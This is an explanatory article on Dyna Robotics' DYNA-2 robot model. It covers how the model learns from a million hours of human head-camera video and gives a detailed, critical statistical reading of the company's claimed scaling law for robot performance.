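# DYNA-2 and the Scaling Law for Robots Trained on Human Video

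## What Dyna Robotics claimed in August 2026

DYNA-2 is a model that controls robots. Dyna Robotics, a company in Redwood City, California, announced it on 10 August 2026 and reported training it on more than one million hours of egocentric human video. This kind of video is filmed from the viewpoint of the person acting, usually with a head-mounted camera. A million hours is about 170 years of waking life. The footage shows people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, and contains no robots.

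Dyna Robotics (2026) drew a larger conclusion from this in its press release, announcing the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". It wrote that "robot performance improves smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data" and reported no plateau. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a measured error or score changes as data, model size or computing power grows. Developers of language models have used scaling laws for years to decide how much data and hardware to buy. If one held for robots too, a company could estimate how much its next million hours of video would improve its robots before paying for them.

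Dyna has a commercial stake in the answer. Two of its founders, Lindon Gao and York Yang, previously built Caper AI, a maker of smart shopping carts, and sold it for $350 million; the third, Jason Ma, was a research scientist at DeepMind. The company raised $23.5 million in March 2025 and another $120 million that September, according to Francis (2025), in *Dyna Robotics raises $120 million to advance robotic foundation models*. By then its first model, DYNA-1, was running robots in hotels, restaurants, laundromats and gyms, and Dyna reported a success rate above 99% over 24 hours of non-stop work. Its main business was towels and laundry, and it still is, judging by Taku, the wheeled, two-armed robot that Dyna unveiled in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Taku used Dyna-2.1, a later version of DYNA-2, to take laundry from the washer to the shelf in an hour-long demonstration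 that the company describes as autonomous and uncut.

### Why robots are short of data

Developers trained the first large language models on text that people had already written. GPT-3 used about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) from the internet, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no such stock, so somebody has to make the data.

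One of the most common ways to make robot training data is teleoperation. A person steers a robot by hand through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. In training, the model predicts the robot's next movement from the images and state at one moment, and an algorithm adjusts the model to bring that prediction closer to what the operator did. The recordings suit the robot's body very well because they come from that body. But each hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful.

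Collecting a million hours of teleoperation would take 500 robots and 500 operators a full year, working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, even if every recording were usable.

Filming people is much easier to divide among many contributors. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, describes an open design for a head-mounted recording rig whose parts cost less than $200. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) used footage from 14,000 people, averaging about two hours each, in more than 1,000 types of scene. Contributors can also record while doing work that needed doing anyway. Even so, Dyna's million hours is more than twenty times the 44,000 hours that *DreamDojo* presented in February 2026 as the largest collection yet for pretraining a world model (a model that predicts how a scene will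 change).

The video contains no robot commands. It shows a hand turning a key, but does not record the motor instructions that would make a pair of steel grippers do the same, and the hand and the grippers move differently. Roboticists use the word "embodiment" for a particular body, human or robot, with its own joints, hands and cameras. Dyna claims that experience recorded in one embodiment improves performance in another, and that performance keeps improving as more recordings are added.

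### Training and testing a robot model

Training has two stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the larger stage, and in DYNA-2 it uses the human video. Post-training is small and uses demonstrations from the robot that will do the job. DYNA-1 was a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. DYNA-2 is a world-action model and starts from a video model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a world-action model as one that predicts both what will happen next and what the robot should do.

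To look for a scaling law, Dyna pretrained the model on four datasets containing 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of human video. Each larger dataset includes the smaller ones. This series is the data ladder, and each size is a rung. When researchers give the model from each rung the same post-training and test, they can attribute differences between rungs to the human video.

Researchers can run the test in two quite different ways. One is offline prediction, in which no robot moves. Researchers take a recording kept out of training, have the model predict the movements in it, and compare the prediction with what happened. *Motus2* (2026), a paper on another model for dexterous manipulation, describes a typical version. The model generates several short sequences of movement for each recorded moment. The researchers average them and compute the mean squared error, which is the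 average squared difference between the predicted and recorded positions of the wrist and hand. A lower error is better. The method is inexpensive, works on thousands of recordings, and produces finely graded scores to which researchers can fit a curve.

A rollout is one attempt at a task by a physical robot under the model's control. Rollouts are slow and expensive, and their scores are coarse because an attempt, such as turning a key, either succeeds or fails. But they measure what a customer such as a laundromat pays for. Better offline prediction may not lead to better rollouts, because in offline prediction the recording always supplies the next situation, however bad the last prediction was, while in a rollout the robot has to continue from wherever its own mistake has left it. A small fall in average error may remove the one slip that ruined every attempt, or it may just as easily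 improve movements that were already good enough.

### How to read a power law

Most scaling laws are power laws. For an error that falls as data grows, the formula is

error = a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data, here in hours, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the measurements. The number a only sets the overall height of the curve. The exponent b carries the news. Each tenfold increase in D multiplies the error by 10^(−b), whether the step is from 1,000 hours to 10,000 or from 100,000 to a million.

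In an invented example, two models both start with a test error of 0.500 after 1,000 hours. One has an exponent of 0.05 and the other 0.30.

| Hours of data | Error if b = 0.05 | Error if b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.446 | 0.251 |
| 100,000 | 0.397 | 0.126 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.354 | 0.063 |

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which is a gain of about 11%. With 0.30 the multiplier is 0.501, and the error halves. For small exponents there is a shortcut: multiply b by 230 to get the approximate percentage gain per tenfold increase. (For 0.05 this gives 11.5%, slightly too much.)

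Both columns make a perfectly straight line on the usual chart. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log(error) = log(a) − b × log(D)

and this is the equation of a straight line with slope −b, so long as both axes are logarithmic. The straightness shows that the percentage gain is the same at every step. How large the gain is depends on the slope, and the eye judges slope badly, because whoever draws the chart can stretch the vertical axis until a fall from 0.500 to 0.354 fills the frame. To halve its error, the model with the exponent of 0.05 would need about a million times as much data.

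Under a power law, the improvement "with every added hour" keeps shrinking as the hours accumulate. In the 0.05 column, the first 11% improvement takes 9,000 extra hours and the last 11% takes 900,000, so an hour near the top of the ladder yields less than a hundredth of the improvement of an hour near the bottom. The curve still never goes flat, so Dyna's statement that there is no plateau is compatible with either large or tiny gains, depending on the exponent.

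*Motus2* reports an error that, plotted on a linear axis, falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of data hours, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours. This means each tenfold increase in data lowers the error by a fixed amount, whereas under a power law it would lower the error by a fixed fraction. The two curves are almost impossible to distinguish over a single tenfold range with modest gains, but they diverge at larger amounts of data, which anyone using the law to plan a budget would want to predict.

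### What the claim contains

Dyna's sentence about smooth and predictable improvement bundles together several assertions that could be true or false separately.

One claim is that a scaling law exists. Scores that rise from rung to rung show a trend, but a law also needs a formula, and "predictably" implies that the formula would have forecast results before anyone measured them. With only four rungs, a good fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will pass fairly close to almost any four points that fall steadily. A harder test would be to fit the curve to the three smaller rungs and then forecast the result at the largest.

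Dyna also claimed that human data alone produced the improvement. The claim applies only to pretraining. Dyna reports that it used no robot data at that stage, but the same press release describes adapting DYNA-2 to each robot with "a few hours of local fine-tuning", which uses robot data. The release describes the training as using video alone, although DYNA-2 also learned from estimates of how the filmed hands moved.

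The claim about transfer to robots matters most to a customer and is the easiest to blur. "Robot performance" could refer to the error in predicting a robot's recorded movements, or to success in rollouts. A law that held for prediction error might not hold for success, and a law measured only on human video would show nothing about robots. The introduction to TMTPost's *对话Dyna Robotics*, a long October 2026 interview with Ma, is more careful. It says that with more human video, the model got better at predicting the actions of robots that were absent from its pretraining. This claim is only about prediction, so it is much narrower than the one in the press release.

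Dyna's finding of no plateau applies only to the range it measured, which ends at a million hours, though the company writes of a clear path to ten million. Many real curves follow a power law for a while and then level off at an error that more data of the same kind will not remove, and the bend may not be visible until one is close to it. Ma was fairly modest about the field's progress, telling TMTPost that robotics is probably somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, with less data than language models had at the GPT-3 stage.

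Finally, Dyna claimed to be first, and whether that is true depends heavily on what exactly it claims to have done first. DYNA-2 may well be the first robot model pretrained on a million hours of human video. But its scaling law is not the first in robotics, since GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data, already had one, and EgoScale had reported one from human video. The claim in Dyna's headline therefore depends heavily on the word "true". The combination of using only human video, covering a thousandfold range, and measuring the effect on robots might still be new.

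### What Dyna released

Dyna published the press release and a technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, which describes the model, the ladder and the tests. The report is on the company's website, and papers that build on it, such as *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), cite it there.

The press release lists 15 benchmark tasks, while the technical report lists 14 for physical robots. The press release also gives 13 minutes of robot data for a bottle-cap task, while the report gives roughly ten. The newsletter topicqueue noticed the bottle-cap discrepancy, and it also points out that the most quoted figure from the launch, a rise in success from 20% to between 80% and 90%, comes from a single manufacturing task. These problems are minor, but the technical report is the better source where the two documents differ.

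Dyna did not release the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the code or the dataset, so nobody outside the company can run DYNA-2 or retrain it on the same video to check whether the curve is the same. Dyna also designed, ran and scored the main tests itself. However, 27 of the 39 robot tasks that it used for offline prediction come from a public dataset called xdof ABC. According to topicqueue, this makes a partial replication possible. That is true, but the four pretrained models are not public, so another laboratory would first have to collect its own human video and train its own series of models.

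## How DYNA-2 learns from human video

People wearing head-mounted cameras record the video used to train DYNA-2. Dyna films some of it and gets the rest from data partners, topicqueue reports. The largest supplier, according to 新智元's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), was Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that equips people with cameras and records them at everyday work. The article, which is promotional, lists housewives, restaurant cooks, car mechanics, fruit pickers and people who look after the elderly among the camera wearers.

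Maxinsights began with GoPros, but people turn their heads while they work, and their hands kept leaving the picture, its founder, Yuan Yuguang, recalls in 网易's *对话Maxinsights* (2026). Software can only guess afterwards what a hand did outside the picture. The company now uses headsets with a much wider view. One model has six cameras covering 270 degrees, and four of them point mainly at the hands and parts of the body.

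### Turning hand movements into action labels

To learn control from video, the model needs action labels, which record the movement made at each moment. Teleoperation produces these labels automatically, but for human video, software has to estimate the movements from the images.

The software first finds each hand and estimates where its joints are in three dimensions. Distance from the camera is hard to estimate because, in a single image, a small hand nearby looks much like a large hand further away. A second camera helps, and so does knowing the usual proportions of a human hand. The software also has to separate the movement of the hand from the movement of the camera, because when the wearer looks left, a hand resting on the table slides to the right of the picture. Maxinsights handles this with simultaneous localisation and mapping, which works out the wearer's path through a room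 while building a map of the room. According to 新智元, the company's software can also follow hands that are blurred or partly hidden behind an object, and people check only the small share of cases in which the software is unsure. This is the supplier's general process, and Dyna may have labelled its own copy of the footage differently.

According to topicqueue, Dyna's labels come from wrist poses and grasp signals. A wrist pose is the wrist's position and orientation, each of which can be described with three numbers. A grasp signal shows whether the hand is holding something. In its simplest form, it is one number between 0 (open) and 1 (closed).

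Suppose a person reaches for a mug. The label for one tenth of a second might record that the right wrist moved 3 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre down while the grasp stayed at 0. When the fingers close around the handle a moment later, the wrist hardly moves and the grasp goes from 0 to 1. The same seven numbers could describe the motion of a robot arm with a gripper. Researchers call such labels pseudo-actions because they have the form of robot commands but describe a person's movement.

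They leave out much of what a hand does. A person unscrewing a bottle cap with their fingertips barely moves the wrist, and a camera does not measure how hard the fingers press. The robot's arms may also be unable to follow the path of a human wrist. Dyna co-founder Jason Ma told TMTPost that transfer improves as the robot's shape gets closer to a person's, which is one reason the company builds a half-humanoid on a wheeled base.

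Tracking errors have a consequence for the scaling law too. When Dyna tests a model on human video, it compares the prediction with another estimated label, and that label contains errors of its own. If those errors have nothing to do with the prediction, the mean squared error has two parts:

measured error = error against the true movement + average squared tracking error

More training video can shrink the first part but not the second, so the curve must eventually flatten even if the model becomes perfect. Robot recordings do not have this problem because the robot's own sensors measure the movement.

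Dyna Robotics uses "video data alone" to mean video without robot data. The video still has action labels, though they can cover only part of a collection. In one side experiment, Dyna used 250,000 hours of video with action labels and up to 750,000 more hours for video prediction only.

Other developers avoid hand tracking. *DreamDojo* uses latent actions, which are compact codes that a network learns to infer from the change between video frames. This makes unlabelled video usable. But a latent action has no fixed meaning in centimetres or degrees, so developers need some robot data to connect the codes to a real arm. Dyna's labels have a physical meaning from the start, but they include tracking errors.

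### Two transformers

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of small blocks of numbers, called tokens. Its main operation is attention, in which each token draws information from other tokens, and a mask determines which ones. Language models use one transformer for a sequence of text, while DYNA-2 uses two, one for video and one for actions, each with its own layers. NVIDIA calls this kind of design a mixture of transformers.

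gmagazine, in a repost of an article from the news site MarkTechPost, describes the arrangement in some detail. The video tokens are compressed pieces of the picture. The action tokens make up an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the model predicts in one go. The action transformer also receives proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions.

The two streams use different masks. Video tokens use a causal mask, so a frame can draw on earlier frames but not later ones. Otherwise, the model could use later frames to predict earlier ones. Action tokens can draw on one another in both directions because all the movements in a chunk belong to one plan. For example, how the wrist should turn at the start of a reach depends on how the hand must grip the handle at the end. Action tokens can also draw on the context video, the frames that the camera has already recorded.

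The video tokens attend to the text but the action tokens do not, so a written instruction such as "pick up the blue cup" can affect the robot's movement only through the way the video transformer processes the scene. Dyna's engineers also made the action transformer shallower than the video transformer and connected it to the video stream at an early layer. They say this makes the robot respond faster without reducing performance.

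gmagazine describes the two stacks of layers as attending to each other, although the only connection it spells out runs from the recorded video to the actions. This connection is also the one that matters most for control. When the video transformer gets better at representing how a towel folds or a lid turns, the action transformer has better information to work with.

### Learning by removing noise

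DYNA-2 learns to predict both video and actions through flow matching, a method in which a network turns random noise into a realistic result in small steps. Image and video generators use it widely. For actions, training works as follows. The computer takes a recorded action chunk x₁ and a random chunk of the same size, x₀. It picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

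At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action. The network sees the mixture, the value of t and the context c, which here means the recorded video and the proprioception. It must predict the direction from the noise to the action, x₁ − x₀. In its standard form, the loss is

loss = average of ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

where v is the network's prediction. In words, the loss is the squared distance between the direction that the network predicted and the correct one, averaged over many examples, many random chunks and many values of t.

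For example, suppose the recorded movement is a single number, 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network predicts 1.2, covering the remaining three quarters of the way from −0.1 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the recorded movement.

There are often several good movements for the same task. For example, some people reach around a vase on the left and others on the right. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to different movements, so the model can go either way. Training the network to output the movement directly would be simpler, but a network trained to minimise its average error will output a path between the two and hit the vase.

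DYNA-2 has a second loss of the same form for video, in which x₁ is the compressed future video and the context includes the text. Training minimises the two together:

total loss = action loss + w × video loss

The weight w sets how much video prediction counts. The action and video predictions share part of the network, and gmagazine describes them as separate marginal velocity fields. The velocity fields are the predicted directions. "Marginal" means that the model learns which actions are likely given what the camera has seen, and separately which future videos are likely, so it does not have to predict one specific future before it chooses an action.

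### Acting without generating video

When DYNA-2 controls a robot, the video transformer processes the recent camera images, and the action transformer turns random noise into an action chunk. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras record the result, and the cycle repeats. DYNA-2 does not generate future video during this cycle. It does not need to, because the action transformer never received the noisy future video as an input during training.

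This saves a lot of time. Dyna's full video generator takes about 10.2 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, to produce a three-second clip from three camera views. A robot that waited for each clip would be idle most of the time. Dyna also trained a faster version that takes one step instead of 100 and produces the same kind of clip in 0.11 seconds, though with less motion than real footage.

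DYNA-2 learns how objects behave by predicting video during training. When it controls a robot, it reacts to what the cameras have recorded. Ma's description of it in the press release as a model that "imagines how the physical world moves before taking action" is therefore fair for training but misleading about the robot at work. Dyna found that training with video prediction reduced errors on unseen robots, so it appears to matter a great deal.

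Other world-action models generate predictions of the future while they act. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) puts video and action tokens in a single sequence, and at each step the model produces both predicted images and the corresponding actions, so that each can inform the other. A robot using such a model may act on a false prediction. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Chen (2026) found that existing world-action models often predict motion wrongly in open-ended surroundings and then act wrongly. Chen attributes this partly to video models that were not optimised for handling objects, and partly to carelessly added action components, which can make a video model generalise worse. DYNA-2 generates no frames while it acts, so it cannot act on a bad one, but it could still have learned a wrong idea of how things move.

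### DreamZero and the other world-action models

Ye, Ge and colleagues introduced an earlier model of this kind, NVIDIA's DreamZero, in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* in February 2026. They argued that vision-language-action models generalise well over meaning but struggle with physical motions they have not seen, especially in new surroundings. For example, a model pretrained on images and text may identify a corkscrew and its purpose but not the hand motion needed to turn it, which video at least shows.

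The same argument underlies DreamZero and DYNA-2, and both start from a pretrained video model. DreamZero learned actions from robot data, while DYNA-2 learned only actions estimated from human hands during pretraining and was not trained on robot commands until post-training. DreamZero also generates video together with its actions. World-action models existed before DYNA-2, and Dyna's contribution was to train one on human video at several very different scales and compare the results.

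This type of model has since spread to companies known for image and video generators. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) has seven billion parameters (learned numbers) and is built on a network that the company had pretrained on video, images and audio. Runway's *Praxis-1* likewise builds on the company's video pretraining to control robots. Both have open weights. Like DYNA-2, the driving planner SimWAM predicts future video during training and skips this step when it acts, according to topicqueue.

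Comparing these models with one another reveals little about what makes any of them good. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that they tend to differ simultaneously in the underlying video model, the connection between video and actions, the training signal and the way they act. In one of its tests, on a set of long simulated tasks, additional training on robot video with a causal design raised the success rate from 68.4% to 97.8%. Anyone comparing two companies' models could easily mistake such a gain from a change in the training recipe for an effect of more data.

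### The data ladder

Dyna avoids this problem by comparing versions of DYNA-2 trained on four nested sets of video, each with the same proportion of hours from each source. If one supplier provided 60% of the million-hour set, it also provided 600 hours of the 1,000-hour set. Dyna tested every version on the same 100 hours of human video, which it had kept out of all four training sets.

Without fixed proportions, differences between the sources could have produced the curve. If the first 1,000 hours had come from a supplier with shaky cameras and poor hand tracking, and most of the rest from a better one, the error would have fallen as the dataset grew, but because the footage was better, not because there was more of it. Each larger set also contains all the smaller ones, so it cannot do worse merely because it lost some particularly useful footage. Dyna used the same test set for every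 dataset size, so the test was equally hard each time.

The ladder does not separate hours from variety. A larger set will usually show more people, rooms and objects, and any of these may help more than the extra time. How much the variety grows depends on how Dyna chose the footage. If it picked short clips at random, the 1,000-hour set could include a few minutes from thousands of people, but if it picked whole recording sessions, the same set might show only a few hundred kitchens and workshops. gmagazine reports the fixed proportions but not whether Dyna picked clips or whole sessions.

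The same uncertainty affects the test set. Keeping the 100 hours out of training ensures that the model isn't tested on footage it trained on, but the training data may still include the same kitchen filmed on another day. As the training set grows, it becomes more likely to include other recordings of the people and rooms in the test. Part of the improvement on human video could come from familiarity with those people and rooms. Robot recordings are a better test in this respect because they were not made in the human contributors' kitchens.

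### What else may have changed between rungs

Increasing the data a thousandfold forces a developer to make other choices about training, and these can change the shape of the scaling curve. Neither the press release nor gmagazine's summary of the technical report gives the number of training steps for each amount of data, the number of passes over the data, the model's size, the computing power or the number of training runs.

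Steps and passes are probably the most important. A training step adjusts the model using one batch of examples, and a pass means going through the whole dataset once. With four datasets of such different sizes, Dyna could not keep both the same. The two extremes look like this:

| Hours of video | Passes, if every model gets the same steps as one pass over a million hours | Steps, as a share of the largest model's, if every model gets one pass |
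|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

If every model trains for the same number of steps, the one with the smallest dataset goes through its 1,000 hours a thousand times. It may overfit, meaning that it memorises those hours and does worse on anything new. Dyna saw overfitting in a version of DYNA-2 trained on actions without video prediction. If every model instead makes one pass through its data, the one with the smallest dataset gets a thousandth as much training as the one with the largest, and may be undertrained. Both choices make the small datasets look worse than they are, which makes the curve steeper. The fairest method is to train each model until its score on separate validation data stops improving, and then compare the best versions.

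If Dyna could not afford to finish training on a million hours of video, the effect would be the opposite. The last point would be too high, and the true curve would be steeper than the measured one.

The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data processed. If every model made one pass through its data, the largest used about a thousand times as much computing power as the smallest, and the curve shows the combined effect of more data and more computing power. That may be enough for a company planning its budget, since it would have to pay for both, but a scientist who wants to know what the video itself contributes would want to separate the two effects.

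The size of the model matters even if Dyna kept it the same throughout. Scaling laws for language models often include a separate term for size:

error = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. If N stays fixed, more data cannot reduce the error below the sum of the first two terms. Tracking errors in the labels raise this minimum further when the test uses human video.

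A floor can make the exponent look much smaller than it is. For example, an invented model could have a floor of 0.400 and, at 1,000 hours, another 0.100 of error that falls with an exponent of 0.30. Its total error on the four rungs would be 0.500, 0.450, 0.425 and 0.413. A plain power law fitted to these numbers has an exponent of only about 0.03, which suggests that more data has little effect, even though it removed almost nine tenths of the error it could remove. If Dyna had instead used larger models for larger datasets, the floor would have dropped from rung to rung, and some of the improvement would have come from model size.

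Finally, two training runs on the same data give slightly different results, because each starts from different random numbers and sees the examples in a different order. With four evenly spaced rungs, the first and last points have the most influence on the slope. If the million-hour model's error came out 2% lower by chance, the fitted exponent would rise by about 0.0026. That hardly matters for an exponent of 0.30, but it is 13% of an exponent of 0.02. Repeating the runs on the two smaller rungs would take comparatively little compute and would show how much results vary by chance.

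Dyna scaled the hours of human video in pretraining and clearly held the robot data fixed. For the physical tests, it gave the model from each rung the same demonstrations for a given task, never more than ten hours, and mixed in no human video at this stage.

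## Prediction error on human video and on unseen robots

Before adding any robot data, Dyna gave the four pretrained models two offline tests. In one, the models predicted hand movements in the 100 hours of human video that Dyna had kept out of training. In the other, they predicted the movements of robots in recordings of 39 tasks. The robot test was zero-shot, which means that the models had no training data from the robots in it. Dyna's technical report contains these results:

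| Hours of human video | Human video: MSE | Human video: accuracy@0.5 | Human video: accuracy@0.1 | Robots: MSE | Robots: accuracy@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 40% | 1.7% | 0.180 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 44% | 2.1% | 0.174 | 7.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 45% | 2.4% | 0.124 | 13.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 47% | 2.6% | 0.117 | 15.9% |
| Power of D in the fit | −0.0184 | +0.0203 | +0.0606 | −0.0713 | +0.139 |
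| R² of the fit | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.918 |

MSE is the mean squared error, so lower is better. Accuracy@0.5 is the share of predictions within 0.5 of the recorded movement, and accuracy@0.1 is the share within 0.1. R² measures how closely a fitted curve follows the results. It equals 1 when the curve passes through every point and 0 when it does no better than a flat line at the average result.

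Written out, the two power laws for error are

error on human video = 0.0691 × D^(−0.0184)

error on robots = 0.306 × D^(−0.0713)

with D in hours. Every measure improved at every rung, on people and on robots.

The accuracy thresholds are in rescaled units, not centimetres, because developers usually rescale actions before training so that positions, angles and grasps have comparable sizes. The thresholds also seem to apply to a whole predicted movement, not to each number in it. The 1,000-hour model's average squared error was 0.062. A number that is off by more than 0.5 has a squared error above 0.25, so at most a quarter of the numbers could be that far off. If the thresholds applied to each number, accuracy@0.5 would therefore be at least 75%, but it was only 40%.

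Accuracy@0.1 grew by about half over the ladder, the largest relative gain on human video. It started very low, though, and even the million-hour model met the tight threshold less than 3% of the time.

Dyna also measured the mean absolute error, which does not square the mistakes. On human video it fell from 0.140 to 0.127, or 9%. If every mistake had shrunk by 9%, the squared error would have fallen by almost 18%, but it fell by 13%. More video must therefore have reduced the large mistakes by a smaller percentage than the small ones. On a real robot, the large mistakes are presumably the ones that cause failures such as knocking over a cup.

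### The 39 robot tasks

The robot recordings come from two stationary platforms, each with a pair of YAM arms, an inexpensive type that many laboratories use. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies through practice, describes a station of this kind. Each arm has six joints and a gripper. One camera points down from a pole, and each wrist has its own camera. The pole camera's view is fairly similar to what a person standing at the table would see, but a headset has no equivalent of the wrist cameras.

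Twelve of the tasks are Dyna's own. The other 27 come from ABC-130K, a public dataset from the robot-data company XDOF and several universities. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh et al., 2026) describes it as the largest open collection of teleoperated robot data so far, with 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours. Some tasks are simple, such as throwing bottles into a bin, while others require a lot of dexterity, such as folding a paper plane or getting a credit card out of a wallet.

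Dyna used 27 of the 195 ABC tasks, or about one in seven. A laboratory with its own series of models could check whether those 27 are typical by running all 195.

XDOF restricts access to the dataset, but independent developers already train on copies of it. *YAM World Model*, a small video model for these arms, reportedly got worse after its developer added 39 ABC recordings to the training data. The part that compresses images reproduced the ABC footage much less faithfully than the developer's other YAM footage. Recordings from the same type of arm can evidently differ a good deal in lighting, camera position or processing. Anyone repeating Dyna's test would have to prepare the recordings exactly as Dyna did to get comparable error levels. The slope should depend less on this preparation, since every model in a series would be tested on the same recordings.

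The test also needs a common description of movement. Allshire and colleagues' policies use joint positions (14 numbers for the two arms and grippers), while DYNA-2's labels for human video describe wrists and grasps. The two can be related geometrically, because an arm's segment lengths and joint angles determine where its gripper is.

### What ten times more video buys

A tenfold increase in data reduces the error by about 4% on human video (a factor of 10^(−0.0184), or 0.959) and by about 15% on the unseen robots (a factor of 10^(−0.0713), or 0.849). The exponent for robots is nearly four times as large.

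Halving the error requires multiplying the data by 2^(1/b). For unseen robots, that factor is about 17,000. Starting from a million hours, Dyna would need 17 billion, roughly what it would get if everyone on Earth wore a camera for two hours. For human video, the factor is about 2 × 10^16, which would require far more hours than all humans have ever lived.

The MSE on robots fell by 35% between the smallest and the largest rung, from 0.180 to 0.117, but squaring the errors makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. The square root of the MSE, which is closer to the typical distance between the predicted and the recorded movement, fell by 19%. Halving that distance would take about 280 million times as much data.

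Dyna Robotics calls its discovery a "cross-embodiment transfer scaling law". The trend has the same direction for people and robots, but the two fits have quite different exponents, so a single law does not describe both.

Although the model was trained only on human video, its predictions improve faster on robots than on people. One likely reason is that the labels for human video contain tracking error, which robot recordings do not. Suppose this error adds 0.050 to the MSE on human video (an invented figure, though the true one must be below about 0.054). The remaining error on the four rungs would be 0.012, 0.007, 0.006 and 0.004. More video would then have removed two thirds of this remaining error, with an exponent of about 0.15. The small exponent on human video is therefore weak evidence that the model was learning slowly.

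Another reason is that the models had more to learn about robots, which none of them had seen in training. The people in the test video resemble those in the training video, so a thousand hours of that video already teaches a model much of what it needs to predict them.

### The jump between 10,000 and 100,000 hours

The press release describes the improvement as smooth. These are the reductions in error from each rung to the next:

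| Increase in video | Fall in error on human video | Fall in error on robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 hours | 8% | 3% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | 2% | 29% |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours | 4% | 6% |

A power law would give the same percentage improvement at every step. The human-video results are reasonably close to that, given that they are rounded to three decimal places, so the true middle figure could be anywhere from 0% to 3.5%. The robot results don't fit a power law, because about four fifths of the total improvement came from a single step. Accuracy@0.5 shows the same jump, from 7.4% to 13.6%. Dyna's researchers also report an inflection between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

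Two flat lines, at about 0.177 for the two smaller datasets and about 0.120 for the two larger ones, fit the robot errors better than a power law does. Their R² is about 0.985, compared with 0.884 for Dyna's fit. The comparison slightly favors the flat lines, because the position of the step between them comes from the results. Still, the four errors look more like a step than a smooth decline.

Chance may explain part of the jump. The model card for *dreamzero yam molmoact2*, a version of NVIDIA's DreamZero adapted to YAM arms, gives an idea of how much such scores can vary. On a small test of 20 samples, the error differed by about 0.0007 between neighbouring checkpoints (versions of the model saved during the same training run), and one checkpoint's error was only 0.0023. Dyna's test is much larger, so its scores should vary less. But averaging over 39 tasks doesn't remove noise that affects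 all of them together, such as a training run that happens to turn out badly.

A little bad luck in one run could explain the curve's unusual shape. If the 10,000-hour model had scored 0.155 instead of 0.174, the three reductions would have been 14%, 20% and 6%, and the curve would look fairly ordinary. Repeating that run two or three times would show whether the score was bad luck. Training a model on 30,000 hours would also help, and it would need only 3% as much video as the largest model.

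The jump could also be real. Perhaps a model needs to see a certain variety of people, tools and rooms before it learns something about objects that holds true whatever hand moves them. The human-video results fit this idea, because the models hardly got better at predicting people between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, so whatever changed was specific to transfer. A less interesting possibility is that the training schedule suited the larger datasets better, for instance because the models with little data repeated that data too many times.

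Whatever its cause, the jump matters for planning with the law. Increasing the video from 1,000 to 10,000 hours reduced the robot error by 3%, so a company that checked its progress at that point might reasonably have abandoned the approach. At 100,000 hours, the sharp fall in error would have encouraged the same company to pay for 900,000 more, which would have reduced the error by another 6%.

### What four points can establish

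With only four points, an R² of 0.884 is weaker evidence of a trend than it may seem. If the amount of video made no difference and the results varied only through normally distributed noise, the chance of four points giving a correlation at least as strong as r, in either direction, would be 1 − |r|. The robot fit has a correlation of about 0.94 (the square root of 0.884), so noise alone would produce one at least as strong about 6% of the time. For human video, the figure is about 4%.

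The video probably had an effect, since both errors fell with each increase in the amount of video and other laboratories have found similar trends. The exponent remains uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the robot exponent, calculated from the four published errors, runs from slightly below zero to about 0.15. At the top of that range, ten times more video would reduce the error by 29%, twice the reduction in Dyna's fit.

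Dyna also claims that the improvement is predictable. A power law fitted to the published results for the three smaller dataset sizes forecasts a robot error of 0.108 at a million hours, but the actual error was 0.117. Assuming no change from the 0.124 at 100,000 hours would have been slightly more accurate. On human video, the same method forecasts 0.053 and the actual error was 0.054, but the curve is so flat that a forecast was unlikely to miss by much.

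The choice of formula is another source of uncertainty. *HumanScale* (2026), a study of robot models pretrained on up to 5,000 hours of egocentric video, fits its results with the fixed-subtraction pattern already seen in *Motus2*:

error = a − b × ln(D)

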